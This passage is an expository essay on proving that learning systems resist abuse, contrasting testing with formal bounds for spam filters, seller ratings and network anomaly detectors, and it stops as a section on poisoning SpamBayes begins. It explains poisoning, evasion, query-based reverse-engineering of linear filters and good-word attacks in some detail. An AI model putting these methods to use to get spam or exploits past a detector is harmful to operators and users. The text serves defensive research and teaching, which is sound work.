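# Proving that learning algorithms resist abuse: spam filters, reputation systems and security monitoring

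## Why competing interests call for proof as well as tests

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of ways to withstand them. Some of the earliest targets were everyday security tools. Email providers train filters to separate spam from ordinary mail, and companies monitor their networks with programs that learn what normal traffic looks like. Online shops turn customers' ratings into scores for sellers. All of these systems take in data from people who may profit from the system's errors. The operator is whoever runs the system and is harmed by its errors. An attacker is anyone who supplies data to gain from those errors.

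The machine-learning researchers Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov argued in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) that tests alone cannot show a learning algorithm to be safe where competing interests are at stake, as in security monitoring, games, spam protection and reputation systems. They wrote that anyone who wants to claim such an algorithm's "immunity to abuse" must first prove certain security properties of it. In the 2012 journal version, which has the same title, they omit the list of examples and narrow the claim to immunity against manipulated data, but still call for proof.

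### How a classifier and an anomaly detector learn

A classifier learns from examples that come with the right answer. For a spam filter, these are old messages labelled "spam" or "legitimate". The program turns each message into numbers, such as how often each word occurs, and in the simplest designs it gives each word a weight. Training searches for the weights that minimize a chosen measure of error on the labelled messages. The filter then scores a new message by adding up the weights of its words, and blocks the message if the score passes a threshold.

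An anomaly detector learns what normal data looks like and flags whatever lies far from it. It needs no examples of attacks, so it can catch an exploit (input crafted to break into a program) that nobody has seen before. Kloft and Laskov studied one of the simplest kinds, the centroid detector. It computes the average, or centroid, of *n* normal data points, c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n, and flags a new point x if the distance ‖x − c‖ exceeds a threshold θ. In their experiments, each point represented a request to a web server, and its coordinates recorded which runs of three consecutive bytes the request contained. Network traffic changes with the time of day and the programs in use, so operators retrain such detectors regularly, in the extreme case after every new point.

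Both kinds of system produce false positives, which are harmless items treated as harmful, such as a job offer in the spam folder. They also produce false negatives, which are harmful items treated as harmless. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The right setting depends on a cost function, which measures how good or bad each outcome is for a party. For most people, missing a job offer is worse than seeing an unwanted advertisement.

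### Data from a supplier who gains from errors

Learning theory gives a reason to expect that a system that did well on old data will do well on new data, provided that both are drawn from one fixed, though unknown, probability distribution. The error rate on messages held back from training is then a fair estimate of the future error rate. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, describe this as taking the phenomenon to be "impartial", meaning that the observations may be noisy and poorly understood, but the process that generates them does not obstruct the learner.

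The assumption that new data will resemble the test data fails when someone who supplies the data profits from errors. Suppose a filter misses one spam message in a hundred on a held-out sample. A spammer who finds one of the missed messages can send a million copies, and the filter then misses close to 100 percent of that spammer's mail, although it has not changed. Statisticians had already studied learning when training and test data differ in distribution. As Kloft and Laskov point out, that work still treats the data as randomly generated, whereas an operator facing an adversary has to plan for the worst possible difference.

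A spammer can reword messages until they pass the filter, for example by padding an advertisement with words common in business letters. If the provider retrains its filter on incoming mail, the spammer also writes part of the training set and can send messages solely to change what the filter learns.

A reputation system's learning algorithm may only average ratings, and its weak point is who supplies them. A seller can open accounts under invented names and use them to give itself five stars or a rival one star. Computer scientists call such accounts sybil identities.

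Network traffic is a less obvious case, because the attacker often cannot alter files on the protected machine. The attacker can still send it requests, which Kloft and Laskov compare to having permission to append to the training data but not to overwrite it. If the detector retrains on the requests it has accepted, a long series of slightly odd but acceptable requests can shift the centroid towards an exploit until the exploit looks normal.

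### Poisoning, evasion and what the attacker wants

Poisoning means supplying training data to change what a system learns, as in the slow drag on the centroid. Evasion means altering an input so that a trained system misjudges it, as in the padded advertisement. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that researchers demonstrated evasion against spam filters in 2004, and poisoning against programs that write worm signatures in 2006 and against spam filters in 2008.

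Attacks also differ in the mistakes they try to cause. An integrity attack causes false negatives, which let harm through. An availability attack makes the system unusable, often by causing so many false positives that the operator switches it off. Either kind can target the trained system or its training data. For example, an attacker can mount an availability attack on a trained detector by flooding it with junk that sets off false alarms, which Kloft and Laskov call a "red herring" attack. A spammer can do something similar through the training data by teaching a filter to block ordinary business mail. NIST adds a further aim, extracting private information about the training data or the model, which has its own literature.

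These distinctions matter for any claim of security because a defense against one attack may not protect against another, and can even help it. For example, a detector that stops learning whenever false alarms rise above a limit may resist a poisoner who wants to sneak an exploit past it, but a vandal who only wants it to stop learning can do that by causing enough false alarms.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

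Computer security normally assumes that attackers know how a system works. This follows from a principle named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, which says that the strength of a security device must not depend on keeping its design secret. Designs leak, attackers can take products apart, and a secret shared by thousands of installations is hard to replace once it is exposed.

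Kloft and Laskov apply the principle to learning systems. They assume that the attacker knows which algorithm the operator runs and how it works, and they cite Lowd and Meek's 2005 demonstration that an attacker can reverse-engineer a deployed classifier. An anomaly detector's training data and exact learned model are also hard to keep secret, since anyone who can eavesdrop on traffic to the same application can collect roughly the data the detector trained on. Kloft and Laskov therefore assume that the attacker knows the trained model precisely at every stage.

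Other analyses assume a weaker attacker. The NIST report distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can do, but they are still a threat, because recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries to get past a classifier.

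### From tests to proof

Kloft and Laskov demand proof because security concerns events that could happen, whether or not they happen on average, while an experiment shows only what did happen. Let A be the set of attacks open to the attacker and g(a) the attacker's gain from attack a. A claim of immunity has the form "for every a in A, g(a) is at most B". A tester who tries some attacks a₁, …, aₖ and records the largest gain gets a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve, but the operator needs an upper limit.

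In ordinary quality control, a large enough sample closes most of this gap, but it does not when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one attack in a million succeeds and a tester tries ten thousand at random. There is about a 99 percent chance that all ten thousand fail. The result is a sound estimate of how often random inputs cause trouble, but an attacker does not pick at random and has every reason to search for the attack that works and use it repeatedly.

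Kloft and Laskov did not conclude that somebody should prove machine learning secure in general. They doubted that the question of the "security of machine learning" has a single answer, and they thought it hard to imagine an analysis that gave meaningful results for any attack in every circumstance. What they proposed was analysis of specific attacks on specific algorithms. They had set out the method a year earlier, in Laskov and Kloft (2009), *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, and the journal paper gives it in four steps:

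1. Formalise learning and attack. The analyst writes down where the data come from, how the system updates itself, the cost function of each party, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can manipulate.
2. Specify the constraints. A constraint is a stated limit on what the attacker can do, for example the share of traffic under the attacker's control, the size of a permitted change, or the rate of false alarms beyond which the operator would notice.
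3. Find the optimal attack, which is the permitted strategy that gains the attacker most. This can be a mathematical proof or a numerical search, and it can cover a single move or a long campaign.
4. Bound the gain from that attack. The bound may concern the probability of success, the number of attempts that the attacker needs, or the distance by which the attacker can shift the model.

The attacker's goal, knowledge and constraints make up the attack model. A guarantee is a proved bound on what any attacker within that model can achieve.

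A seller's rating can be taken through all four steps by hand. The system displays the average of ratings from 1 to 5, and the seller wants the highest possible average. The constraint is that false ratings make up at most a share ν of the total. The optimal attack is to give five stars every time, because raising any rating raises the average. If honest customers average m, the display then shows (1 − ν)m + 5ν, a gain of ν(5 − m). With 180 honest ratings averaging 3.2 and 20 false ones, ν is 10 percent and the score rises from 3.2 to 3.38. Since m is at least 1, the gain can never exceed 4ν, which is 0.4 stars when ν is 10 percent. A tester who tried ten fours and ten fives would have seen the score rise only to 3.33, and might have reported that as the damage.

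The guarantee does not hold without the constraint. With 1,620 false ratings, the same seller reaches 4.82. Kloft and Laskov found that the centroid detector's security also depends on a constraint. An attacker who controls all the traffic can subvert the detector with a modest amount of data, but one who controls a small enough share fails no matter how long the attack lasts.

A numerical search for an optimal attack can prove that a system is vulnerable by finding a damaging attack, but a search that finds none may have missed one, so it is only a test, although a better one than before. Kloft and Laskov could not derive the attacker's progress against one variant of their detector and had to simulate it. The simulation was enough for their purpose because the attack worked.

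### The comparison with ciphers

Kloft and Laskov liken this way of measuring security to the analysis of cryptographic algorithms. In both fields, the analyst specifies what the attacker knows and can do, then works out how much the best attack within those limits can achieve. Vassilev and colleagues also compare machine learning with cryptography. They write that modern cryptography often relies on algorithms formally proven secure under certain conditions, but that no such information-theoretic proofs exist for the learning algorithms widely used today.

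The one-time pad is the standard example of such a proof. It hides a message perfectly if the key is random, as long as the message, and never used twice. Most ciphers in daily use have no proof this strong. People trust them partly because of mathematical arguments and partly because skilled people have tried for decades to break them and failed. So cryptography is a less tidy model than it first appears, and it gives some support to the idea that a long record of hostile testing is evidence of security.

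A cipher's user can make the main condition of the proof true by generating a random key, but the operator of a learning system cannot generate honest customers or honest traffic. The proof for the centroid detector assumes that the honest data are independent draws from a fixed distribution centred where the detector started. This is the old assumption of a fixed distribution, now limited to the honest data. But operators retrain because honest traffic changes over the months, and to the extent that it does, the theorem does not apply to their detectors.

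### Testing the argument

A proof covers only the attacks in its model. The bound on the seller's rating holds against false accounts, but not against a seller who breaks into the database. It also does not cover a seller who pays real customers for praise, unless the analyst counts that praise among the false ratings. Kloft and Laskov exclude evasion and the red-herring attack from their analysis, so even a perfect result about poisoning would not protect an operator from an attacker who disguises an exploit as ordinary traffic.

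Mathematical proof also cannot establish whether a constraint holds in practice. If a proof assumes that an attacker sends at most a tenth of the traffic, someone has to measure or enforce that limit on each network, which requires tests and monitoring.

Tests can also refute a claim of immunity, since one successful attack within the attack model exposes an error in the proof or in the program that implements it. They can show whether a bound is tight, meaning that real attacks come close to it. A true bound can be useless if it rules nothing out, as with a guarantee that no seller will gain more than four stars on a five-star scale. Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would need 15.2 percent of the traffic for one exploit, and in simulation the attack succeeded with 16 percent and failed with 14. An operator can therefore use the formula as a guide for this detector and this kind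 of data.

Defences without proofs have repeatedly failed for image classifiers, the most heavily studied case of evasion. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues bypassed several published defences that worked by hiding the information an attacker uses to improve an attack, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 more with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Vassilev and colleagues recount both reviews and describe a history of defences being tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones. Tests of language-model defences in 2025 repeated the pattern.

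Better tests, rather than proofs, are one possible response to these episodes, and Tramèr and colleagues recommended that researchers design adaptive attacks against every new defence. Such attacks are a better test than a fixed list of old ones. But the results depend on the skill and patience of the tester, who is often also the inventor of the defence, and a defence that nobody breaks in 2026 may still be broken in 2027.

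A more awkward objection is that real attackers seldom look for the optimal attack. A study by Apruzzese and colleagues, cited by NIST, examined a commercial detector for phishing pages. Among 4,600 pages on which the detector's image classifier was uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by computing optimal perturbations. A bound on all permitted attacks covers crude attacks as well as optimal ones, but only if they fall within the constraints the proof assumes. Many guarantees for image classifiers hold only for changes below a certain size, measured pixel by pixel, and cropping a logo can easily exceed that limit. An operator may therefore be protected against optimal perturbations that no attacker attempts, yet remain vulnerable to simple image edits. This is a reason to base the constraints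 on what attackers do, and it doesn't undermine the logic of the proof.

Proof also has drawbacks. Some defences provide a certificate, which is a guarantee computed for one trained model or one prediction. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to an input many times over and returns the model's most frequent answer. It then uses the counts of each answer to calculate how much the input could change without changing the result. NIST reports that this method lowers accuracy, and that formal verification, which checks a model's output by logical methods, requires heavy computation. An operator may have no practical way to obtain a proof for a large, changing model.

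The argument for proof therefore holds only in a limited form. A credible claim of immunity has to specify the algorithm (including its retraining rule), the attack model, the quantity the proof bounds, and the bound itself. An example is "The displayed average of ratings from 1 to 5 rises by at most 0.4 stars if false ratings are no more than a tenth of the total." A reader can dispute every part of that claim, whereas "Our filter is robust against poisoning" is too vague to dispute in this way, even if it is true.

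### What law and official guidance require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ones to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model evasion. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Providers must declare levels of accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to state an attack model or a bound on an attacker's gain, or to provide proof.

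These duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products. Technical standards are meant to specify what "appropriate" means in practice, but the European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and in spring 2026 the European Commission still described the work as ongoing. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in the provisions and call for legal terms closer to those used in machine-learning research.

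Ordinary spam filters fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission lists them as an example of minimal-risk or no-risk AI, for which the Act introduces no rules, and *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, classes them in much the same way. The Act therefore leaves operators to decide how much assurance is enough for the application with the longest history of attack and defence.

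The NIST report is voluntary guidance in the United States. Vassilev and colleagues write that most of the defences they catalogue are empirical, used because they seem to work, and that the next discovery may defeat them. Tramèr showed that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. Making a model more robust often makes it less accurate, and results from different papers routinely cannot be compared because there are no common benchmarks. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing before deployment, and advise organisations to consider further measures for high-stakes systems. Testing, they argue, can close off many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than some attackers are willing to make. They call the results so far on certified defences against poisoning encouraging, and ask for them to be extended to more general assumptions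 about the data and to more complex models.

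## A spam filter facing a spammer with a budget

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering on the basis that an attack isn't worth making if it costs more than it earns. Naive Bayes filters, the standard kind at the time, worked well until spammers learned to insert words typical of ordinary mail and break up suspicious words with stray punctuation. Programmers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks, and every round meant more manual work for the operators. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work by calculating the spammer's best edit in advance and building a filter that counters it.

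### How naive Bayes scores a message

A naive Bayes filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam from the words it contains. During training it counts how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within each class. That is false of real language, but it lets the filter multiply the words' probabilities together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

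log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

Here x is the message and xᵢ indicates whether word i is present. Each term in the sum is the log odds of one word. A word that occurs in 20 percent of spam and 2 percent of legitimate mail adds about 2.3 to the score, while one that occurs in 2 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate mail subtracts about 0.9. Researchers call a word that lowers the score a good word.

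The threshold depends on how the operator scores each decision. In one of their settings, Dalvi and colleagues gave the operator 1 point for each correct decision, and took away 1 for each missed spam and 10 for each false positive. Blocking a message then raises the expected score only if the message is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as to be legitimate, which puts the threshold at ln 5.5, or about 1.7. If a false positive loses 1,000 points, the message has to be about 500 times as likely to be spam.

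### The spammer's calculation

The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets past the filter and nothing for each one the filter blocks. Each edit to a message has a cost, which may be partly money but also includes the harm to the sales pitch. A message that no longer sells anything is useless to the spammer even if it gets through.

A message's gap is the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. If the gap is zero or less, the message already passes and the spammer leaves it alone. Otherwise, the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of edits that closes the gap, and makes them if they cost less than the 20 points at stake. If they cost more, the spammer sends the message unchanged.

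Finding the cheapest set is an integer program, meaning an optimization problem whose variables have to be whole numbers. Let δᵢ be 1 if the spammer makes edit i and 0 if not, let Wᵢ be the cost of that edit, and let Δᵢ be the amount by which it lowers the score. The spammer's problem is then:

minimize Σᵢ Wᵢδᵢ, subject to Σᵢ Δᵢδᵢ ≥ gap and δᵢ ∈ {0, 1}

Suppose a message scores 2.0 above the filter's threshold, and the spammer knows three good words that lower the score by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Any two lower it by at most 1.6, so the spammer needs all three, which lower it by 2.2. Getting the message through earns the spammer 20 points. If each word costs 1 point, the disguise costs 3 and the spammer uses it. At 8 points per word, it costs 24, and the spammer is better off giving up on the message.

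When all edits cost the same, the spammer can take the best words first. Unequal costs make the problem harder because it then resembles the knapsack problem of choosing items of different weight and value for a bag of limited capacity. Suppose the gap is again 2.0, and the spammer can make one edit that removes 1.5 at a cost of 3 and two that each remove 1.0 at a cost of 2.5. The first edit removes the most per unit of cost, but a spammer who starts with it needs another edit and pays 5.5 in total. The two smaller edits close the gap for 5.

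Dalvi and colleagues showed that the spammer's problem is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, and therefore NP-hard. This means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. But this gives no protection in practice, because the spammer can round the log odds to whole units, such as tenths of a point, and build a table of the cheapest way to remove 1 unit, 2 units and so on, considering one word at a time. The work grows with the gap times the number of possible edits, and finer rounding brings the answer as close to the true optimum as the spammer likes.

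### The filter's counter-move

An operator who knows how the spammer edits can work backwards from the message that arrives. Plain naive Bayes estimates how often spammers write this exact message. The adversary-aware filter instead estimates how often they write any message that they would have edited into this one. If A(x) is the spammer's best edit of an original x, the probability of seeing x′ becomes:

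P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

The spammer in the example adds no more good words than necessary, so the disguised message is only 0.2 below the threshold. If the filter removes the word worth 0.6, the remaining message is 0.4 above the threshold, so a spammer would have had reason to disguise it. The filter adds the probability of this possible original, and of others like it, to the evidence for blocking the message.

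Checking every possible original would take far too long. Dalvi and colleagues proved that if a spammer's cheapest disguise for some original is x′, then undoing only some of the edits also gives a message whose cheapest disguise is x′. The filter can therefore look for originals by changing one word at a time, and add up their probabilities. The result is a lower limit on the full sum, which was enough in the experiments.

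The formula also removes false positives. Suppose a message scores as spam, but a spammer could easily have disguised it. A spammer who follows the model would have done so, so the formula assigns the message zero probability of being spam, and the filter delivers it.

### Results on Ling-Spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. They gave the spammer three sets of permitted edits. In the simplest, the spammer could add up to 20 words, at 1 point each. In another, the spammer could add up to 200 characters, at 0.1 points each. In the third, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, at 1 point each.

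With the penalty for a false positive set at 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages out of 481:

| Spammer's edits | Plain naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, priced by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam message past plain naive Bayes. By the operator's cost function, that filter was slightly worse than having none, because it caught no spam and still blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer added words, the adversary-aware filter reduced missed spam to its level before the attack and blocked no legitimate mail. It recovered less when the spammer used synonyms instead, missing 164 spam messages and blocking one legitimate message.

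The test favored the adversary-aware filter because the simulated spammer made exactly the edits it was designed for. The spammer calculated those edits against plain naive Bayes, assuming the operator still used it. An adaptive attack would have targeted the adversary-aware filter itself, and the figure of 93 is no evidence of how the filter would have performed against one.

### What Dalvi and colleagues did not prove

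This work takes the first three of Kloft and Laskov's four steps by stating what both sides want, limiting what the attacker can do and computing an optimal attack. It does not take the fourth, which is to bound the attacker's gain. The table records how many messages got through in one collection under one attack, and no theorem limits how many could get through if the attack were different.

The analysis also assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this is unlikely in practice, though they thought each side could make a rough guess. They also assumed that the spammer has not tampered with the training mail, which no longer holds when a filter retrains on the mail it receives.

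The main results cover one move by the spammer and one reply by the operator. For longer play, a natural goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists in a restricted version of the game, where every edit is either impossible or costs exactly one unit. They thought computing equilibria in general was hopeless, since even ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 possible messages and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters.

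They simulated repeated play instead, letting the spammer learn a new naive Bayes model of the current filter in every round. When the spammer could add words, the operator's results kept alternating between two values. In one round the spammer added the best good words to messages, which made those words common in spam, so they stopped counting as good. The spammer then switched to other words, the original ones disappeared from spam, and they counted as good again. The adversary-aware filter beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the cycle leaves the operator without a final error rate to rely on.

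### Counting the spammer's test messages

Few spammers can look up a filter's weights. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) calls the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and measures the attacker's effort in queries, which are test messages the spammer sends to an account behind the filter to see whether they get through. The spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and wants a message that passes at no more than k times the lowest possible cost. An attack counts as efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which includes the number of features.

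Lowd and Meek proved that linear filters, which add up weighted features as naive Bayes does, can be attacked efficiently. If features can take any numerical value and the cost is proportional to the change, the spammer only needs to alter the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. To find it, the spammer takes a message that barely passes and varies one feature at a time until the filter's decision flips. The size of the change needed reveals the feature's weight. The spammer can then get as close as desired to the lowest-cost change that gets the spam through.

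Words are harder, because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, which puts it among the hard problems described above. But the spammer can find a good message without solving that problem if all word changes count equally. The spammer starts from the legitimate message and treats each word in which it differs from the ideal spam as a change. The spammer then undoes any unnecessary change and replaces any two changes with one new change wherever the message still passes. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful ones in the current message, so another replacement would still be possible.

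They tested the method on two filters, naive Bayes and a maximum-entropy model, which is also linear but learns its weights differently. Both were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. Using only the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, the spammer typically needed 34 changed words and 25,000 queries to beat naive Bayes, and 12 words and 10,000 queries to beat the maximum-entropy model. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the spammer could change fewer words but needed more queries, up to 6.5 million in the worst case. No disguise changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words, and the proved limit was 2 times. These figures exclude runs in which the search could not start because the spammer found no single word that tipped the decision. This happened in 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 percent against the maximum-entropy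 model.

The theorem is a guarantee for the attacker, so keeping a linear filter's weights secret delays a patient spammer but does not stop one. Sending twenty-five thousand test messages is still an obstacle if the provider limits test accounts or retrains the filter in the meantime, and Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge gained from one filter would work against later ones. They hoped for filters that are provably hard to reverse-engineer but did not offer one.

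Spammers can also use fewer queries by drawing on what they know about ordinary mail to choose words that make spam look legitimate. Lowd and Meek studied these good-word attacks in a companion paper on the same Hotmail data. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, summarize that paper as finding that adding 30 to 150 good words significantly raised the spammer's success rate. The attack works only if added content can lower the score, which some malware detectors prevent by design.

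### Looking for the point where both sides stop

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues criticized Dalvi's approach for leaving the two sides in a never-ending game, and tried to predict where such a game would settle. One of their examples is a detector that flags any computer sending more than a certain number of emails a day, since infected computers send spam. The attacker cuts the volume to just below the limit, but not to nearly zero, because that would earn nothing. The operator could lower the limit, but would then flag too many innocent computers. At that point neither side gains by changing its strategy. If too much spam still gets through, tuning the limit will not help, and the operator has to measure something else. An attribute that works well at first may therefore be a poor choice in the long run.

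*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) studies a game in which the operator and the senders of mail choose without seeing each other's choice. The spammer wants to make a profit rather than do the operator as much harm as possible. An equilibrium is useful advice only if there is exactly one, because if there are several and each side aims for a different one, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

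Brückner and colleagues proved that a single equilibrium exists under certain conditions. The loss functions have to be smooth and convex, and to curve in the same way for both sides. Another condition links the penalty on large weights in the filter to the penalty on the sender for altering messages. In their version of logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, it is enough that the product of the two penalties is at least 1 when all messages matter equally, so a smaller penalty on the sender requires a larger one on the filter's weights. In their experiments, the calculation reached the same equilibrium from every starting point whenever the condition held, and also when the product was too small by a factor of 4. At a factor of 8 or 16, some runs ended at different equilibria or did not settle.

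Brückner and Scheffer published an earlier version of the theorem in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof. The 2012 paper replaces that result.

The equilibrium filter did worse than ordinary logistic regression on unaltered mail but better under attack. The two were compared on a collection of 169,612 emails from a service provider, using a score that combines the share of blocked messages that were spam with the share of spam that the filter blocked. A perfect score is 1. Logistic regression scored 0.957 on unaltered mail and 0.912 when the sender played the equilibrium strategy, while the equilibrium filter scored 0.924 and 0.925.

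Brückner and colleagues also trained filters on old mail and tested them on later mail, without simulating an attack. Across four collections, the equilibrium version did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 59 comparisons and worse in 5. This is better evidence than a simulated spammer can give, because real senders had produced the changes in the mail. But the advantage was largest with small training sets, and training took up to 150 times as long. The researchers also had to choose a value for what it costs senders to alter messages, because they could learn almost nothing about it from recent mail. Guarantees that depend on this cost are hard to use if nobody can measure it.

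### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) extended the problem to anyone, honest or not, who adapts to a published rule. Its opening example is a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads.

Their model has two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant sees it and may change the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so turning a rejection into an acceptance gains 2. Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2, the same rule Dalvi's spammer follows. Jury wants to classify each person correctly based on the original input.

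Suppose the school wants families who own at least 50 books, and a book costs 0.04. A family will buy 49 books for 1.96 but will not buy 50 for 2, so the school can demand 99 books. A family with 50 buys 49 more and gets in, while a family with 49 would need 50 more and stays out. The rule sorts the families correctly, although some have to buy books they don't want.

Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can learn such a rule from labelled examples when costs are separable. A separable cost has the form max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, so it depends on one number for the original input x and another for the changed input y. The cost of buying books has this form. With high probability, the learned classifier's accuracy is within a chosen margin ε of the best any classifier could achieve against a Contestant who responds optimally. The number of examples and the computing time are manageable, and the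 proof does not assume any particular distribution of inputs.

This is a guarantee in the full sense, but its benchmark can be low. If changes are so easy that everybody can look acceptable, even the best classifier does badly, and the theorem guarantees only a result close to that. It also does not directly cover Dalvi's spammer, because the number of changed words is not a separable cost when there are two or more words. Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard for general costs. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) takes this result as given and studies less demanding goals, such as finding locally optimal classifiers.

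Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They roughly estimated how much revenue spammers would lose by changing their messages. Removing a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of a message meant to spread it. The method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the cost estimates were wrong.

Later work relaxed the assumptions of a single round and a published rule. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) compares the operator's average loss over a long series of people with that of the best fixed classifier in hindsight, allowing for how people would have responded to that classifier. An operator can do well by this measure even if the classifier and people's responses keep changing. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines operators who keep the classifier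 secret. People then respond to their own estimates of the rule, which the operator cannot see. An operator who assumes that they respond to the real rule can be misled, so secrecy can hurt the operator.

### How real attackers evade filters

All of these models assume an attacker who calculates. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that this assumption has separated research from practice. A gradient shows which small changes to an input would lower its score fastest, and many published attacks depend on computing it. Their evidence includes the cropped and blurred phishing pages described earlier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network detector, and points to changes that require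 no knowledge of the model.

A much larger collection of phishing pages partly supports this. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, ran seven detectors on 451,000 phishing sites they had gathered between 2021 and 2023. The detectors recognize a fake page by its resemblance to a well-known brand. Most did much worse than on the curated data in earlier papers. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found many crude disguises. Some attackers had changed the color of a logo or removed it, and one had written "facebook" in capitals in a different font. Others had left out the login form that some detectors look for, which suggests some knowledge of how the detectors work.

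This evidence concerns phishing pages and network traffic, and spam may differ. It also comes only from attacks that somebody noticed. Ji and colleagues started from addresses that people had reported, so their data would miss a page that fooled everyone. Still, crude methods work often enough that many attackers have little reason to calculate their attacks.

As before, a worst-case bound also covers crude attacks, and a small result in Dalvi's paper shows how. Let r be the largest reduction in score per point of cost that any edit can achieve. If a message scores more than 20r above the threshold, no disguise costing less than 20 can get it through. If the three good words from the example cost 1 point each, r is 0.9, so no such disguise works for a message scoring more than 18 above the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues used the result only to save computing time, but it amounts to a certificate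 for a single message, and it holds whether the spammer calculates or guesses. On Ling-Spam, it would have protected no messages when the spammer could add words, since all 481 got past plain naive Bayes.

The reply does not work for a filter designed to counter one particular optimal attack. Dalvi's adversary-aware filter assigns zero probability of being spam to a message that a spammer could easily have disguised but didn't. A spammer who sends the original unedited therefore gets it delivered, even though plain naive Bayes would have blocked it. The school's rule has a similar weakness. A family that owns 60 books and buys none falls short of the required 99, so the school turns away a pupil it wanted. Hardt and colleagues allowed for people who adapt less than the theory predicts, and found that mixtures of their classifier and a standard one often gave a good compromise.

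A filter that prepares for the worst can also lose accuracy against ordinary senders. In their tests on later mail, Brückner and colleagues included a worst-case version of the support vector machine, another standard classifier. It assumes that an attacker may delete up to 25 words from each spam message, choosing the deletions that hurt the filter most. It did significantly better than the ordinary support vector machine in 20 comparisons and worse in 30. The equilibrium version, which assumes a spammer who pursues his own profit, did better in 65 and worse in 2, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how much spam a different kind of attacker could get through.

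## A spam filter that learns from the attacker's mail

The spammer in Dalvi's model disguises messages but does not change the filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues instead poisoned the training mail of SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Their availability attack is meant to make the owner switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through. A more selective attacker may only want the filter to block one message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract.

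### How SpamBayes scores a message

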